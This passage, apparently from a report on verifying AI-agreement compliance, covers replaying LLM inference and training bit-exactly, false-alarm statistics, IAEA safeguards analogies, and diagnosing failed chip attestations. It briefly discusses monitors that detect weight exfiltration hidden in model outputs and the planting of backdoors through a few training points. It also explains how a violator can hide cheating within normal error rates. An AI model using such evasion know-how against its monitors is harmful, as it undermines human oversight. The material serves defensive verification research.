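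The parties could make this easier by asking which deviations matter. Karvonen and colleagues suggest measuring the deviation caused by a small deliberate change, such as the 8-bit memory, and tolerating anything no larger. A provider that secretly made that change would pass. That would shortchange a customer who had paid for full precision, but it would probably be harmless under a rule about which model a company may run.

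### What repeated checking does to false alarms

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of score to detect a compromised server that hides stolen data in a model's answers. The false alarm rate for its main result is given as below 10⁻² (one in a hundred) in the abstract, but as 10⁻²% (one in ten thousand) in the body.

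The discrepancy matters because the method classifies single tokens. If errors were independent, with a false-positive rate of one in a hundred tokens, 99% of honest 500-token answers would contain at least one flagged token (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). At one in ten thousand, about 5% would.

Rinberg and colleagues also found that about 0.1% of correctly chosen tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B received the most suspicious score. They therefore added a second test, which treats a token as dangerous only if the model also ranked it low. They deliberately left open how an operator should combine the results over time.

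In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) simulated honest streams of 250 answers from four models. When the operator raised an alarm at the first dangerous token, 98.4% to 100% of the streams set it off. Only 0.4% to 1.75% of honest tokens differed from the replay, but 41% to 87% of honest answers contained at least one that did.

Their remedy is to accumulate evidence. They use 125 honest answers to define what counts as a suspicious answer, namely one with a mismatch across a wide gap, and another 125 to set an upper limit q on how often honest answers are suspicious. The evidence starts at 1. After each new answer, the monitor multiplies it by

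1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the answer was suspicious and 0 if not, and λ is a stake that the monitor sets before it sees the answer. If the provider is honest, suspicious answers occur at most at rate q, so the multiplier is on average no greater than 1. A theorem from probability then limits the chance that the evidence will ever reach 200 to 1 in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. With another 0.5% for the risk that the calibration was unlucky, the total false alarm rate is at most 1%. (The full method does this for seven different gap widths and averages the results.)

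No honest stream set off this alarm in the tests, but some subtle deviations were still undetected after 250 answers. The guarantee holds only while the prompts, model and software resemble those used in the calibration. The operator may have to calibrate again after a driver update or a change in what users ask. Both sides of a treaty therefore need continuing access to machines they trust, and a rule for handling alarms raised between an update and the next calibration.

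Even a well-calibrated alarm can't show whether a failure was deliberate. Rinberg and colleagues note that their check will flag bugs as well as theft, which they count as a benefit because an operator wants to fix both. Karvonen and colleagues mention a real bug that for weeks kept Anthropic's servers from choosing the most likely tokens. In such a case, a verifier should reject H₀, because the provider did not follow the specification, but should not conclude that anyone cheated. The probability that a flagged prover cheated also depends on how common cheating is.

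### Reproducing the rounding exactly

The statistical test tolerates rounding differences. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that a verifier can usually eliminate them. Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ran two popular inference programs without any special settings, and found that they gave exactly the same bits every time if the conditions stayed the same. Changes in conditions had these effects:

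| What changed | Effect on the result |
|---|---|
| Another card of the same chip model | None |
| H100 to H200 | None |
| A100 to H100, or A100 to A40 | Different |
| NVIDIA's CUDA software, 12.8 to 12.9, on an A100 | None |
| CUDA 11.8 to 12.1 | Internal values differed by 1 to 5% |
| Layers spread over 1, 2 or 4 chips in sequence | None |
| Number of requests in the batch | Usually different |
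| Content of the other requests in the batch | None |

The A40 belongs to the same Ampere generation as the A100, so recording only the generation would not be enough. Cankaya lists five things for the prover to record: the chip model, the exact weights, how the work was divided among chips, all software versions, and the batch size at each step. The verifier also needs the sampling settings. Most of these rarely change while a service is running, but the batch size changes constantly. Recording it requires one whole number per step, although a server that mixes new prompts with half-finished answers must record more detail.

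Batch size also matters because a prover could hide work in a batch. Suppose a company declares a batch of eight requests but adds a ninth for a secret project. The extra request may change how the chip adds up the numbers for the other eight, which would alter the last digits of their results. But some neighbouring batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, occasionally gave identical results, and batch size made no difference when the model was reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens.

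A looser comparison would miss this trace. When Cankaya re-ran work from an A100 on an H100 and compared the results approximately, the effect of a wrong batch size was about as large as the ordinary difference between the two chips. The effect of switching between two 4-bit formats was more than 20 times as large. Statistical checks across different chips can therefore reveal a substituted format, but probably not an extra request.

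Some routines remained nondeterministic even under fixed conditions. They use atomic additions, in which parallel threads each add to a shared total as soon as they finish, so the order of the additions depends on which threads finish first. Cankaya found this in one routine for unpacking compressed 4-bit weights, and the same model became reproducible with a different routine. Kimi-K2-Thinking, a large Chinese model, was also nondeterministic because of how it unpacked its 4-bit weights.

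The parties could instead require software that always adds in the same order. According to Cankaya, early routines that ignore batch size slowed processing by about 20%, while the Chinese company DeepSeek reports little loss with its own. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents routines that gave identical results for one type of model layer on three generations of chip. Such software would reduce the number of settings a prover has to record, but the digits could no longer reveal a hidden request, because batch size would not affect them.

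### Checking one chip's work on another

If only the same model of chip can reproduce a result, the verifier must stock every model that provers use. Cankaya avoided this by writing a program that imitates the rounding of NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor. It has to copy every detail, including a 4-gigabyte table of the chip's outputs for one mathematical function. In tests on a small Qwen model, the program reproduced the results of one of the two main types of layer, bit for bit, on the A100, L40, L40S and H100. On the A100 it also reproduced the other type, and the whole model for short texts. The main mismatch was on the H100, where NVIDIA's library sometimes uses an undocumented routine for texts shorter than about 250 tokens. In one such test, 37.9% of the values in one step differed from the chip's.

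*HAWKEYE*, published three months earlier, has a narrower scope. Badash and colleagues fed specially chosen numbers to three generations of NVIDIA chips to work out how the chips multiply matrices. To find the order of addition, for example, they made a group of products cancel to zero and checked whether the group still affected the final digits. Their simulator then matched the chips in all 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 matrices. They left attention (the operation that relates the words of a text to one another) and whole models to future work, and Cankaya covers both. Their tests and the earlier chip studies Cankaya relied on both show that the A100 adds products in groups of eight, which supports both simulators.

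Speed is a bigger obstacle than accuracy. Cankaya calculates that re-running 3,200 randomly chosen answers would have a 96% chance of catching a prover that misreports 0.1% of its records. The basic arithmetic would occupy about three server processors for a day, and he allows at least ten times more for imitating the rounding. But *HAWKEYE*'s unoptimised simulator took 41 to 53 seconds on a desktop-class processor to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. At that speed, the daily sample would need more than 10,000 such processors. Until somebody demonstrates a much faster simulator, a verifier would do better to buy the same chips as the prover and simulate only disputed cases.

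### Does an exact match leave any room for excuses?

Cankaya claims that recording these conditions "removes any plausible deniability in output numerics" and makes verification pass or fail. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a commercial system that checks answers by re-running them, likewise argues that a difference of even one bit would make honest disagreement indistinguishable from dishonesty.

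The claim is right about rounding, because a prover that recorded every condition and used no atomic additions cannot blame a mismatch on the order in which numbers were added. But an agreement would have to ban nondeterministic routines, or a cheating prover could choose one and then blame the mismatch on rounding.

A prover can still offer other explanations, and some will be true. A chip may have silently corrupted a result. The log may list a software version that an automatic update had already replaced. The software may contain a bug that appears only in long use. *TokTier* (2026) describes a replay in which 39 of 40 sampled sessions did not match the output of a widely used tokenizer, the program that turns text into tokens. A comparison of five implementations traced the fault to that tokenizer. After it had processed an opening passage of at least 4,096 characters, it could split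 the same text differently the next time. Every test that started the program afresh passed. A verifier would normally start it afresh too, and so could get a different result from an honest prover that ran exactly the declared software.

Because re-runs are exact, the verifier can test some excuses. If a company declares a batch of eight requests and the re-run fails, the verifier can try seven, nine and ten. If nine reproduces every bit and the other sizes do not, the server almost certainly ran nine requests. But the match doesn't show why the record was wrong, since a faulty counter in the logging software and a hidden ninth request would both produce this result.

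An exact check is also more sensitive to small errors than a statistical one. A single corrupted value in a long answer would barely change DiFR's average, but it could completely change a hash of the final result. Exact matching removes false alarms caused by rounding but adds some caused by small faults and clerical errors.

A failed hash does not show how large the difference was, so a prover could store an approximate fingerprint alongside each hash. Karvonen and colleagues developed one that compresses the model's internal values into a few numbers, and the distance between two fingerprints shows how far apart the computations were. It detected 4-bit quantization from two tokens. If the hash failed but the fingerprints nearly agreed, a wrong batch size or a small hardware error would be more likely than a different model.

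### Training is harder to replay

The tests by Karvonen, Rinberg, Ortega-Fernandez and Cankaya all cover inference, the stage at which a finished model answers questions. *HAWKEYE* covers a multiplication that training also uses, but it does not cover a training run. Many proposed rules concern training, which adds constant communication among chips and a backward pass to work out how to change the weights. Cankaya notes that common routines for the backward pass use atomic additions, though deterministic replacements exist and DeepSeek already prefers them.

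Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) at the company Gensyn give the most complete demonstration in *OPEN-1B*. They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model so that anyone can replay any step, bit for bit, on different hardware. They distinguish determinism, where the same machine repeats its own result, from reproducibility, where different kinds of machine produce the same result. To make training reproducible, they fixed the order of every sum, made the order of the training data independent of the number of machines, and calculated each random number from its position in the run. An auditor can replay the work of all 48 GPUs one after another on a single machine and compare the result with a published hash.

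On the full cluster, the reproducible software ran about five times slower than standard optimised software. The real run also hashed every step, which raised the slowdown to nearly seven times. The model also learned somewhat less well than a comparison model in a standard number format. A company competing at the frontier would be unlikely to accept such a slowdown voluntarily.

A verifier with the same chips as the prover needs only determinism, which may add much less overhead. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports exact replays of all 2,100 tested steps of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It had no false alarms in 15,000 clean records. If those records were independent, the true false-alarm rate under the tested conditions is probably below 0.02%. The result may not carry over to the largest training runs, which use thousands of chips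 and routinely have faults and equipment changes.

*OVIG* (2026) describes exact replay as difficult in optimised training, so it uses the statistical approach. It compares gradients, the calculated adjustments to the model's weights, and accepts differences within a boundary measured in practice. This avoids the slowdown but again raises the question of whose machines define normal variation.

Replaying training in steps can limit the effect of a fault. Tyagi and colleagues warn that the effects of silent corruption can build up over a run. But if the verifier starts each replay from a saved state that the company committed to, only the corrupted step will fail, because later steps start from the corrupted weights and still match. A single failed step in a long run would therefore be consistent with a hardware fault. The verifier still could not ignore it, since a few data points can be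 enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, as Donaghy and colleagues point out.

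## How many alarms would be false?

Even an accurate check can flag more innocent provers than guilty ones if violations are rare. Suppose a verifier checks 10,000 data centres, and 1% of them are breaking the rule. The check detects 95% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of compliant data centres. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones for an AI agreement. The check flags 95 of the 100 violators, but also 495 of the 9,900 data centres that comply. Only 95 of the 590 alarms are true, so a flagged data centre has about a 16% chance of being guilty.

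### What one alarm proves

This is an instance of Bayes' rule, which combines the result of a check with the base rate, meaning how common violations are before anyone knows the result:

P(violation | alarm) = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Here b is the base rate, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. With the figures above, the probability of guilt after an alarm is 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0495) ≈ 0.16. This is about sixteen times the probability before the alarm, but innocence is still more likely.

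The answer depends heavily on the base rate and the false alarm rate. If the detection rate stays at 95%, the probability that a flagged prover is guilty is:

| Base rate | 5% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 49% |
| 1% | 16% | 49% | 91% |
| 10% | 68% | 91% | 99% |

A better detection rate would help much less. Even a check that caught every violator would only raise the 16% to 17%.

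Two states could accept this arithmetic and still disagree about an alarm, because each would have to guess the base rate of cheating. No AI agreement has a track record from which to estimate it. After a single alarm from the 5% check, a state that thinks its rival cheats one time in ten would put the probability of guilt at 68%, while a state that thinks the rate is one in a thousand would put it at 2%.

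### What a second alarm adds

A second check can remove much of the doubt if its errors are independent of the first one's. With a base rate of 1%, the odds of guilt start at 1 to 99. A violator is 19 times as likely to trigger an alarm as a prover that complied (0.95 / 0.05), so one alarm raises the odds to 19 to 99. A second independent alarm multiplies them by 19 again, to 361 to 99, a probability of about 78%.

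But repeating the same check often doesn't give independent evidence. A repaired memory channel or a missing reference file will make an honest chip fail every time. If the first alarm had a cause like that, the second is about as likely from an innocent prover as from a guilty one, so the probability of guilt stays near 16%. If only half of all false alarms recur on a retry, the second alarm multiplies the odds of guilt by 1.9 (0.95 / 0.5), and the probability rises to 27%.

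A different kind of check, such as a re-run after a failed attestation, is more likely to be independent of the first, but one defective chip could still cause errors in both.

Independent checks can improve both error rates at once. If the verifier runs three checks and acts only when at least two raise an alarm, the detection rate rises from 95% to 99.3% and the false alarm rate falls from 5% to 0.7%. If the verifier instead acts on any single alarm, an honest prover that takes a monthly test with a 5% false alarm rate has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²).

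### Rare faults in a large fleet

Even a very low failure rate can produce regular false alarms across a large fleet of chips. If 100,000 AI chips each attested once a day, and one report in a million failed for a benign reason, the fleet would send 36.5 million reports a year and cause about 36 false alarms, or one every ten days. If one chip a year really ran forbidden firmware, and the check caught it, fewer than 3% of the alarms would be true. The failure rate is again illustrative, and the real rate could be far higher or lower.

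Baker and colleagues call hardware errors "very rare in practice" and cite two studies of "soft" memory errors, which corrupt a value but do no lasting damage. The studies found up to 1 and up to 30 errors per billion hours of a device's operation. Even at the higher rate, a single device would average one error about every 3,800 years. But a fleet of 100,000 devices runs for 876 million hours a year, so it would have about 1 to 26 errors in that time.

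Some of these errors would not affect a proof, because they would hit unused memory or an error-correcting code would fix them. Baker and colleagues don't define "device", though. If they mean a single memory chip, an AI processor with several of them would have several times as many errors. The range also leaves out faulty arithmetic, which seems to be more common. If it silently corrupted a result once in every 2 million chip-hours, roughly as in the monitored training jobs described earlier, the same fleet would have about 440 incidents a year. Baker and colleagues recommend redoing computations that show large discrepancies, which would resolve those caused by soft errors but not all those caused by lasting defects.

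### One bad update, 100,000 alarms

The estimate of 36 false alarms a year assumes that chips fail independently. A faulty update or reference file could make every chip in the fleet fail on the same morning, causing as many false alarms as random faults would in 2,700 years. The H200 owner's problem described earlier may have been of this kind, because a missing reference file affects every chip running the firmware version it covers.

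A thousand failures from one update are little more evidence of guilt than a single failure, because one cause explains them all. An inspector who treated them as independent and multiplied the odds of guilt by 19 for each one would mistake an accident for proof of a conspiracy.

The timing of the failures is still useful. In the imagined fleet, three or more random failures would happen on the same day only about once in 18 years. If twenty chips fail in one morning, the inspector can practically rule out unrelated faults and start looking for a shared cause. That cause could be an update or a violation, since an operator that wanted to run unapproved firmware would probably load it onto many chips at once. An agreement should therefore count incidents, each with its own cause, rather than individual alarms.

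### How nuclear inspectors choose a threshold

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Some plants handle plutonium as a powder or a liquid, so the inspectors cannot simply count it, and the measured stock rarely agrees with the books. The agency's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) calls the difference material unaccounted for, or MUF:

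MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg, ships 60 kg and then measures 88 kg, its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 2 kg. In a store of countable items, such as fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero, and inspectors investigate any other figure. They expect some MUF in a plant that processes bulk material.

AI checks divide similarly. An attestation or an exact re-run should match completely, while the statistical test by Karvonen and colleagues allows for some difference, based on how much honest runs normally vary.

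To set a threshold for MUF, inspectors first estimate σ, the standard deviation that measurement errors would produce. They then choose how often they are willing to flag an honest plant. Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, give the detection rate that results from this choice:

detection rate = Φ(M/σ − z)

M is the amount someone has taken. The threshold is z standard deviations above zero, where z is about 1.64 for a 5% false alarm rate and 2.33 for a 1% rate. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the result into a probability.

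The IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium, the amount from which it cannot exclude that someone could make a bomb, is 8 kg. It expects a standard deviation of 1% when a plutonium reprocessing plant balances its books. For an invented plant that processes 800 kg a year, σ would therefore be 8 kg, and the inspectors would have these options:

| False alarm rate | Alarm threshold | Chance of detecting an 8 kg loss |
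|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.6 kg | 9% |
| 5% | 13.2 kg | 26% |
| 20% | 6.7 kg | 56% |

To detect the loss 90% of the time, the inspectors would have to flag an honest plant in 61% of years. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Better measurements reduce both. If σ were 2.7 kg, the inspectors could detect the loss 90% of the time and flag an honest plant in 5% of years.

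Larger plants are harder to check. If the plant processed 8,000 kg a year with the same 1% uncertainty, a test with 5% false alarms would detect an 8 kg loss only 6% of the time, which is barely better than picking plants at random. The Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project at the University of Texas argued in *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014) that the agency could not confidently detect the removal of many bombs' worth of material in time. The project campaigned against the spread of enrichment and reprocessing, so it was not neutral, but the arithmetic for large plants supports its concern. However, the IAEA supplements the books with seals, cameras and unannounced inspections.

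### The IAEA's targets

According to the IAEA's 2001 glossary, the agency usually set the false alarm rate at 5% or less. The 2022 edition gives 1% as an example. Both explain that a low rate limits the false leads inspectors have to investigate. That matters because, as Baker and colleagues note, a common response to an ambiguous finding is to take a plant's physical inventory again, which is slow and costly.

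The detection targets are more modest than one might expect. When inspectors plan how many items to examine, they choose a "high" level of 90%, a "medium" level of 50% or a "low" level of 20%. The IAEA calculates the sample size as

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of items, D is the number that a violator would have to falsify, and β is the acceptable chance of missing them all. If 10 containers out of 1,000 are false, inspectors need to examine 206 for a 90% chance of picking at least one, but only 23 for a 20% chance. The real detection rate may be lower, because a measurement can fail to show that a container is false.

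Inspectors fix the false alarm rate before they run the tests. The parties to an AI agreement should do the same, because if they negotiated a threshold after an alarm, they would already know which of them it would hurt. *Compliance Quantified*, by Avenhaus and Canty, makes the related argument that mathematical models of verification are important for showing that the process is impartial as well as effective.

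### Compute unaccounted for

Baker and colleagues describe a similar balance for AI, called compute accounting. The verifier measures how many hours a data centre's chips were active and works out how many of those hours the declared work explains. A large remainder could mean a secret project. One version of the calculation is:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (theoretical operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

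Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that the work achieves. Training commonly reaches around 50%, but utilisation can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. The verifier therefore has to assume a value, which carries a risk whether that value is high or low.

Suppose a data centre's chips were active for 10 million hours. If the verifier assumes 50% utilisation and an honest operator achieved only 40%, 2 million chip-hours will seem to be missing. If the verifier assumes 40% to protect such operators, a company that secretly achieves 50% can finish its declared work in 8 million chip-hours and use the other 2 million as it likes. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier estimate the utilisation achievable in practice and help honest operators reach it, perhaps with compensation.

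A wrong assumption about utilisation would push every month's balance in the same direction, so more data would not correct it. The IAEA calls this a systematic error and distinguishes it from random error, which repeated measurements reduce.

### A violator who knows the threshold

The calculations so far assume that violations have a fixed probability and size, but a violator can choose both. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) therefore models verification as a game against someone who can manipulate the data. According to *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), the inspector aims to deter violations and, if that fails, to detect them with the highest possible probability and as soon as possible. Maximizing the probability of detection can conflict with detecting violations early.

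In a method the IAEA calls diversion into MUF (material unaccounted for), the violator takes some plutonium, leaves the records accurate and hopes that inspectors will attribute the loss to measurement error. Because the records are accurate, only the size of the loss can reveal the diversion, so the violator has a reason to keep it small.

Suppose a plant measures its material balance every month with an error whose standard deviation is 1 kg, and inspectors raise an alarm if more than 3 kg appears to be missing. Someone who takes 8 kg in one month will almost certainly be caught. Someone who takes the same 8 kg over a year, two-thirds of a kilogram each month, has about a 1% chance of setting off the alarm in any one month and an 11% chance over the year.

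The inspectors can add up the monthly losses. The total stolen by a steady thief grows in proportion to the number of months, but independent random errors partly cancel, so after twelve months the standard deviation of their sum is only about 3.5 kg (√12). An alarm set at 7.4 kg for the whole year would have the same 1.6% annual false alarm rate as the twelve monthly tests together, but it would catch the slow thief 57% of the time instead of 11%.

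Avenhaus and Zamir point out another advantage of adding up the monthly losses. One month's closing stock is the next month's opening stock. If a measurement overstates it by 1 kg, the first month's loss looks 1 kg too small and the second month's looks 1 kg too large, so the error cancels out in the total. They prove that, under standard statistical assumptions and if the timing of detection doesn't matter, the cumulative test is part of an equilibrium. In an equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. If two periods are measured equally accurately, the violator's best plan is to take equal amounts in each.

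But an annual total may come too late. The IAEA estimates that converting plutonium metal into weapon components takes 7 to 10 days. When Avenhaus and Zamir included a loss from late detection, the inspector also had to test the first period separately. In one set of their calculations, making this loss twelve times larger roughly halved the first-period threshold, so the violator took about a third of the material in that period instead of half. The false alarm rate rose from 8% to 11%, while the chance of missing a violation barely changed.

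Their calculations also show that the base rate of violations depends on the penalty for an alarm. As the penalty rose, violations became less frequent, and their figures imply that the share of alarms that were false grew from about 8% to 13%. The violation rates in these examples are unrealistically high, at 41% to 87%, but the same pattern follows from Bayes' rule. Under an agreement that deters cheating well, most alarms are likely to be false.

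### Hiding among broken chips

An AI company could use the same tactic with failed attestations. In the fleet of 100,000 chips, 36 innocent failures a year are normal, but chance alone would often produce 30 or 43. An operator could tamper with half a dozen chips each year, let them fail, and still report a plausible total. Baker and colleagues see a similar risk that a state could combine several ambiguous violations into a significant one.

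A cumulative count would make this harder. Over ten years, six extra failures a year would add 60 to an expected total of 365. That is an excess of about three standard deviations, which would rarely occur by chance. But a secret project might need only a few months, too little time for the count to reveal it.

The count could also make an honest operator look guilty. If the operator's chips wear out slightly faster than the verifier expects, excess failures will accumulate, and a longer count will make the excess more obvious. Compute accounting has the same weakness when an operator's utilisation is slightly below the assumed value. A cumulative test can detect a consistent deviation from what the verifier expects, but it cannot show whether the cause is cheating or a steady bias.

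Avenhaus and Zamir avoid this difficulty by assuming that an investigation after an alarm reveals what the operator took. Nuclear inspectors can at least measure the plutonium again. But when an AI compliance proof fails, the chip may pass every later test, or a restart may have erased the evidence.

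## How can an investigator tell a fault from tampering or a violation?

In the invented data centre, one server with eight chips failed its check at seven in the morning. The operator's engineers would normally restart it and repeat the check. An investigator should stop them, because a restart can erase evidence of what went wrong.

The investigator could then work through seven checks, roughly from the easiest to the most intrusive. No inspectorate has tried this sequence on AI chips. The expected results in the table are inferences from documented faults and proposed verification methods.

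| Check | Hardware fault | Software bug | Tampering by an outsider | Violation by the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve the logs | Earlier errors or a repair on that chip, or nothing | A recent update to the driver or the verifier's program | Gaps, or access that nobody can explain | Gaps, or records that contradict one another |
| Repeat the check | Fails every time or only sometimes | Usually fails until someone changes the software or resets it | Passes if only a report in transit was false; fails if the chip is altered | Fails, unless the operator has put the approved firmware back |
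| Move the work to another chip | The failure stays with the old chip | The failure moves with the work | The failure stays with the altered chip | A false declaration fails on any chip |
| Compare machines with the same firmware | The others pass | The others fail too, whoever owns them | The others pass, unless the intruder reached them | Only this operator's machines fail |
| Identify the failed measurement | A record of the chip's physical state, or a bad signature | A missing file, an expired certificate or the wrong version | Unapproved firmware, or a bad signature | Unapproved firmware |
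| Re-run the disputed segment | One isolated step differs | The results match once the re-run uses the same faulty version | The results match the operator's own copy but not the record the verifier received | The results match only under undeclared settings, or never |
| Consult independent evidence | Power use, traffic and staff accounts fit the declared work | The same | Signs of a break-in, physical or online | Power use or traffic that the declared work can't explain |

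### What to save and what to compare

The investigator needs the verifier's records as well as the operator's, including the signed report, the nonce, the certificates, the reference files and the version of the checking program. If the manufacturer corrects a faulty reference file the next day, the check will start to pass, and the investigator will be able to learn why it failed only from the saved copy. Both sides should hash their logs immediately and exchange the hashes, so that neither can later edit its logs undetected. *EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026) proposes a message format that records the context of each check so an auditor can reconstruct it.

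The first retry should use a new nonce but leave the machine running. If it passes, a dropped connection or an expired nonce becomes a more likely explanation for the original failure. A pass after a restart is less informative. For example, the H100 chips that recovered only after a full stop and start could have held either harmless leftover state or malicious firmware.

An investigator can rerun a computation on another chip but can't do the same with an attestation, because the signing key is inside the original chip. The nearest equivalent is to install the same firmware on a spare chip of the same model and check the spare's attestation. If the spare passes, the original chip is suspect. If it fails in the same way, the firmware or the reference file is the more likely cause.

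An investigator comparing machines should include some that belong to another operator. A faulty update or a deliberate violation could make every machine in one company fail, but only the update would also affect an unrelated company or the verifier's own test machines.

The result of the failed check already contains some of the answers. NVIDIA lists separate fields for whether the verifier could fetch the driver's reference file, whether it could fetch the firmware's, and whether each file's version matched the chip. If the firmware's file never arrived, the verifier had nothing to compare the firmware against, so the failure is not evidence about the firmware. Another field shows whether debugging is enabled. If it is, that would support a developer's claim that they forgot to turn it off, though a violator could also have turned it on.

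### Evidence from outside the chip

Evidence from a separate source is useful because a defective chip or a bad driver is unlikely to corrupt it. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, which could show whether the cluster ran only the declared work, and power sensors, which could reveal undeclared computing. Interviews might expose inconsistent accounts, depending on how well accomplices can lie.

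Each source of evidence can miss a violation. Power records could show that the failed server was idle all week, which would make a secret training run on it very unlikely. But if the server was busy, its power use might not show whether it was running permitted or forbidden training. Network records might also miss a job that fits on one server, because it could send little traffic.

Evidence from outside the chip matters most for separating tampering from a violation, because the chip may look identical in both cases. A measurement can show that unapproved firmware is present, but not who loaded it. The operator may blame an intruder, truthfully or not. Broken seals, door records, remote logins and interviews could help test that claim. None would be conclusive on its own, since the operator controls most of the building's records.

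### Ruling out faults does not prove guilt

Ruling out innocent causes makes the remaining causes more likely, even if the investigator has found no sign of wrongdoing. In the earlier example, a flagged data centre had a 16% chance of being guilty. Leaving tampering aside, suppose hardware faults and software bugs account for 42% each.

The investigator now tests the same firmware on an unrelated operator's machines. Assume that they would fail 80% of the time if the cause is a bug, but only 1% of the time otherwise. If they pass, the investigator runs a stress test on the suspect chip. Assume that this test misses 60% of defective chips, in line with what Zheng and colleagues found at ByteDance, and that sound chips always pass. Bayes' rule gives these probabilities:

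| Finding | Hardware fault | Software bug | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original alarm | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| The unrelated machines fail | 1% | 98% | 0.5% |
| The unrelated machines pass | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| They pass, and so does the suspect chip | 51% | 17% | 32% |

If the unrelated machines fail, the operator is almost certainly innocent. If no test finds a fault, the probability of guilt doubles from 16% to 32%, but a hardware fault that the tests missed is still the most likely explanation. To establish a violation, an investigator therefore needs positive evidence, such as undeclared computing or a match with a known unapproved firmware version.

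### Finding the one step in dispute

When a re-run contradicts a declared result, the two sides may disagree about whose machine is wrong. Refereed computation settles this without having a third party repeat the whole computation. *Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013) describes protocols for a weak client that gives the same computation to several servers it doesn't trust. They guarantee that the client can determine the correct answer if at least one server is honest.

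Suppose a company and a verifier both run a program of one million steps from the same starting state. Each hashes the complete state of its computation after every step, and their final hashes differ. A referee asks both for their hash at step 500,000. If the hashes match, the runs diverged after that step; otherwise, they diverged at or before it. The referee keeps halving the range, which always starts at a step where the hashes match and ends at one where they differ.

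If the company's chip made its error at step 700,000, the search would begin like this:

| Round | Step compared | Hashes | Range still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | Agree | 500,000 to 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 750,000 | Differ | 500,000 to 750,000 |
| 3 | 625,000 | Agree | 625,000 to 750,000 |
| 4 | 687,500 | Agree | 687,500 to 750,000 |
| 5 | 718,750 | Differ | 687,500 to 718,750 |

Twenty rounds are enough, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At the end, both sides agree on the state after step 699,999 and disagree on the state after step 700,000. The referee runs that one step and sees who was right. With 32-byte hashes, the two sides send at most 40 hashes, or 1,280 bytes.

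The referee also needs the parts of the state that the disputed step reads, but not the whole state. If each side hashes its state using a Merkle tree, like the ones in certificate logs, it can reveal only those parts and prove that they belong to the state whose hash both sides accepted.

The ruling identifies the wrong result but not its cause. A company with a defective chip would lose the dispute just as a cheating company would, and so would a verifier with a faulty machine. But the search still helps with diagnosis because it narrows a long computation to one short step. In the computing time needed to re-run the whole job once, an investigator could repeat an average step a million times on the suspect chip. If the chip sometimes produces the same wrong value, a hardware fault becomes much more likely. If it never does, the fault may be too rare to appear in a million runs, as it was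 in some of ByteDance's chips.

### Refereed computation for machine learning

Machine learning makes the search harder in two ways. A single training step can read billions of weights, so the referee has to narrow the search within that step to one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. The two sides also have to get bit-for-bit identical results when both compute honestly.

If one side uses A100 chips and the other uses H100s, their hashes may differ after the first step because the chips round differently. The search would then lead to a harmless rounding difference. The referee's chip might produce a result that matches one side's by chance, or neither side's, and an honest party could lose.

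*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) adapts refereed computation to machine learning. Its RepOps library makes the arithmetic reproducible by fixing the order of operations, so that different hardware gives the same result. The paper describes this approach as a middle ground between fully verified training, which requires heavy computation, and insecure rules of thumb. Reproducibility can still slow training considerably, as it did in the OPEN-1B run.

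The guarantee still requires one honest party. Arun and colleagues point out that the parties must be unlikely to collude or to suffer related faults, as they might if they rent from the same data centre. If both run the same faulty software, they will produce the same wrong answer and no dispute will arise. Rival states are unlikely to collude, but they may well buy the same chips and use the same libraries.

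Arun and colleagues also leave open how to pay the parties for running the work and answering the referee. They suggest borrowing from BoLD, a protocol for settling disputes about computations on blockchains. In *Refereed Learning* (2025), two competing provers help a referee judge models it can't look inside. Choosing the referee for an AI agreement would be both a political and a technical problem.

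### A proof that reveals one bit

Refereed computation requires the parties to reveal part of their work, which compliance proofs are designed to avoid. With an ideal private check, the verifier learns only whether the prover followed the rule. That single bit of information can separate only two possibilities, but the investigator has to distinguish at least four causes.

Failed zero-knowledge proofs are especially hard to diagnose. The verifier has some numbers that don't satisfy an equation, which could result from a corrupted file, a bug in the program that made the proof or a false claim. The numbers are designed not to reveal anything about the secret data, so stronger protection for an honest company's secrets also makes it harder for the company to use the proof to explain a failure.

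More detailed results would help the investigator but could also help a spy. Ounsworth and Tschofenig (2026), in *Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS*, warn that a list of firmware and software versions tells an attacker which known weaknesses to try. Even a count of a machine's restarts could confirm that an attack worked. They also consider verifiers that demand attestations to extract information, which they call a coercive use.

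One recommendation is to disclose as little as possible, so a party that only needs to know whether a machine meets a standard should receive a short status such as "baseline satisfied", not an inventory of the machine's components. This works well as long as the machine passes, but after a failure it would leave an inspector with almost no evidence to examine.

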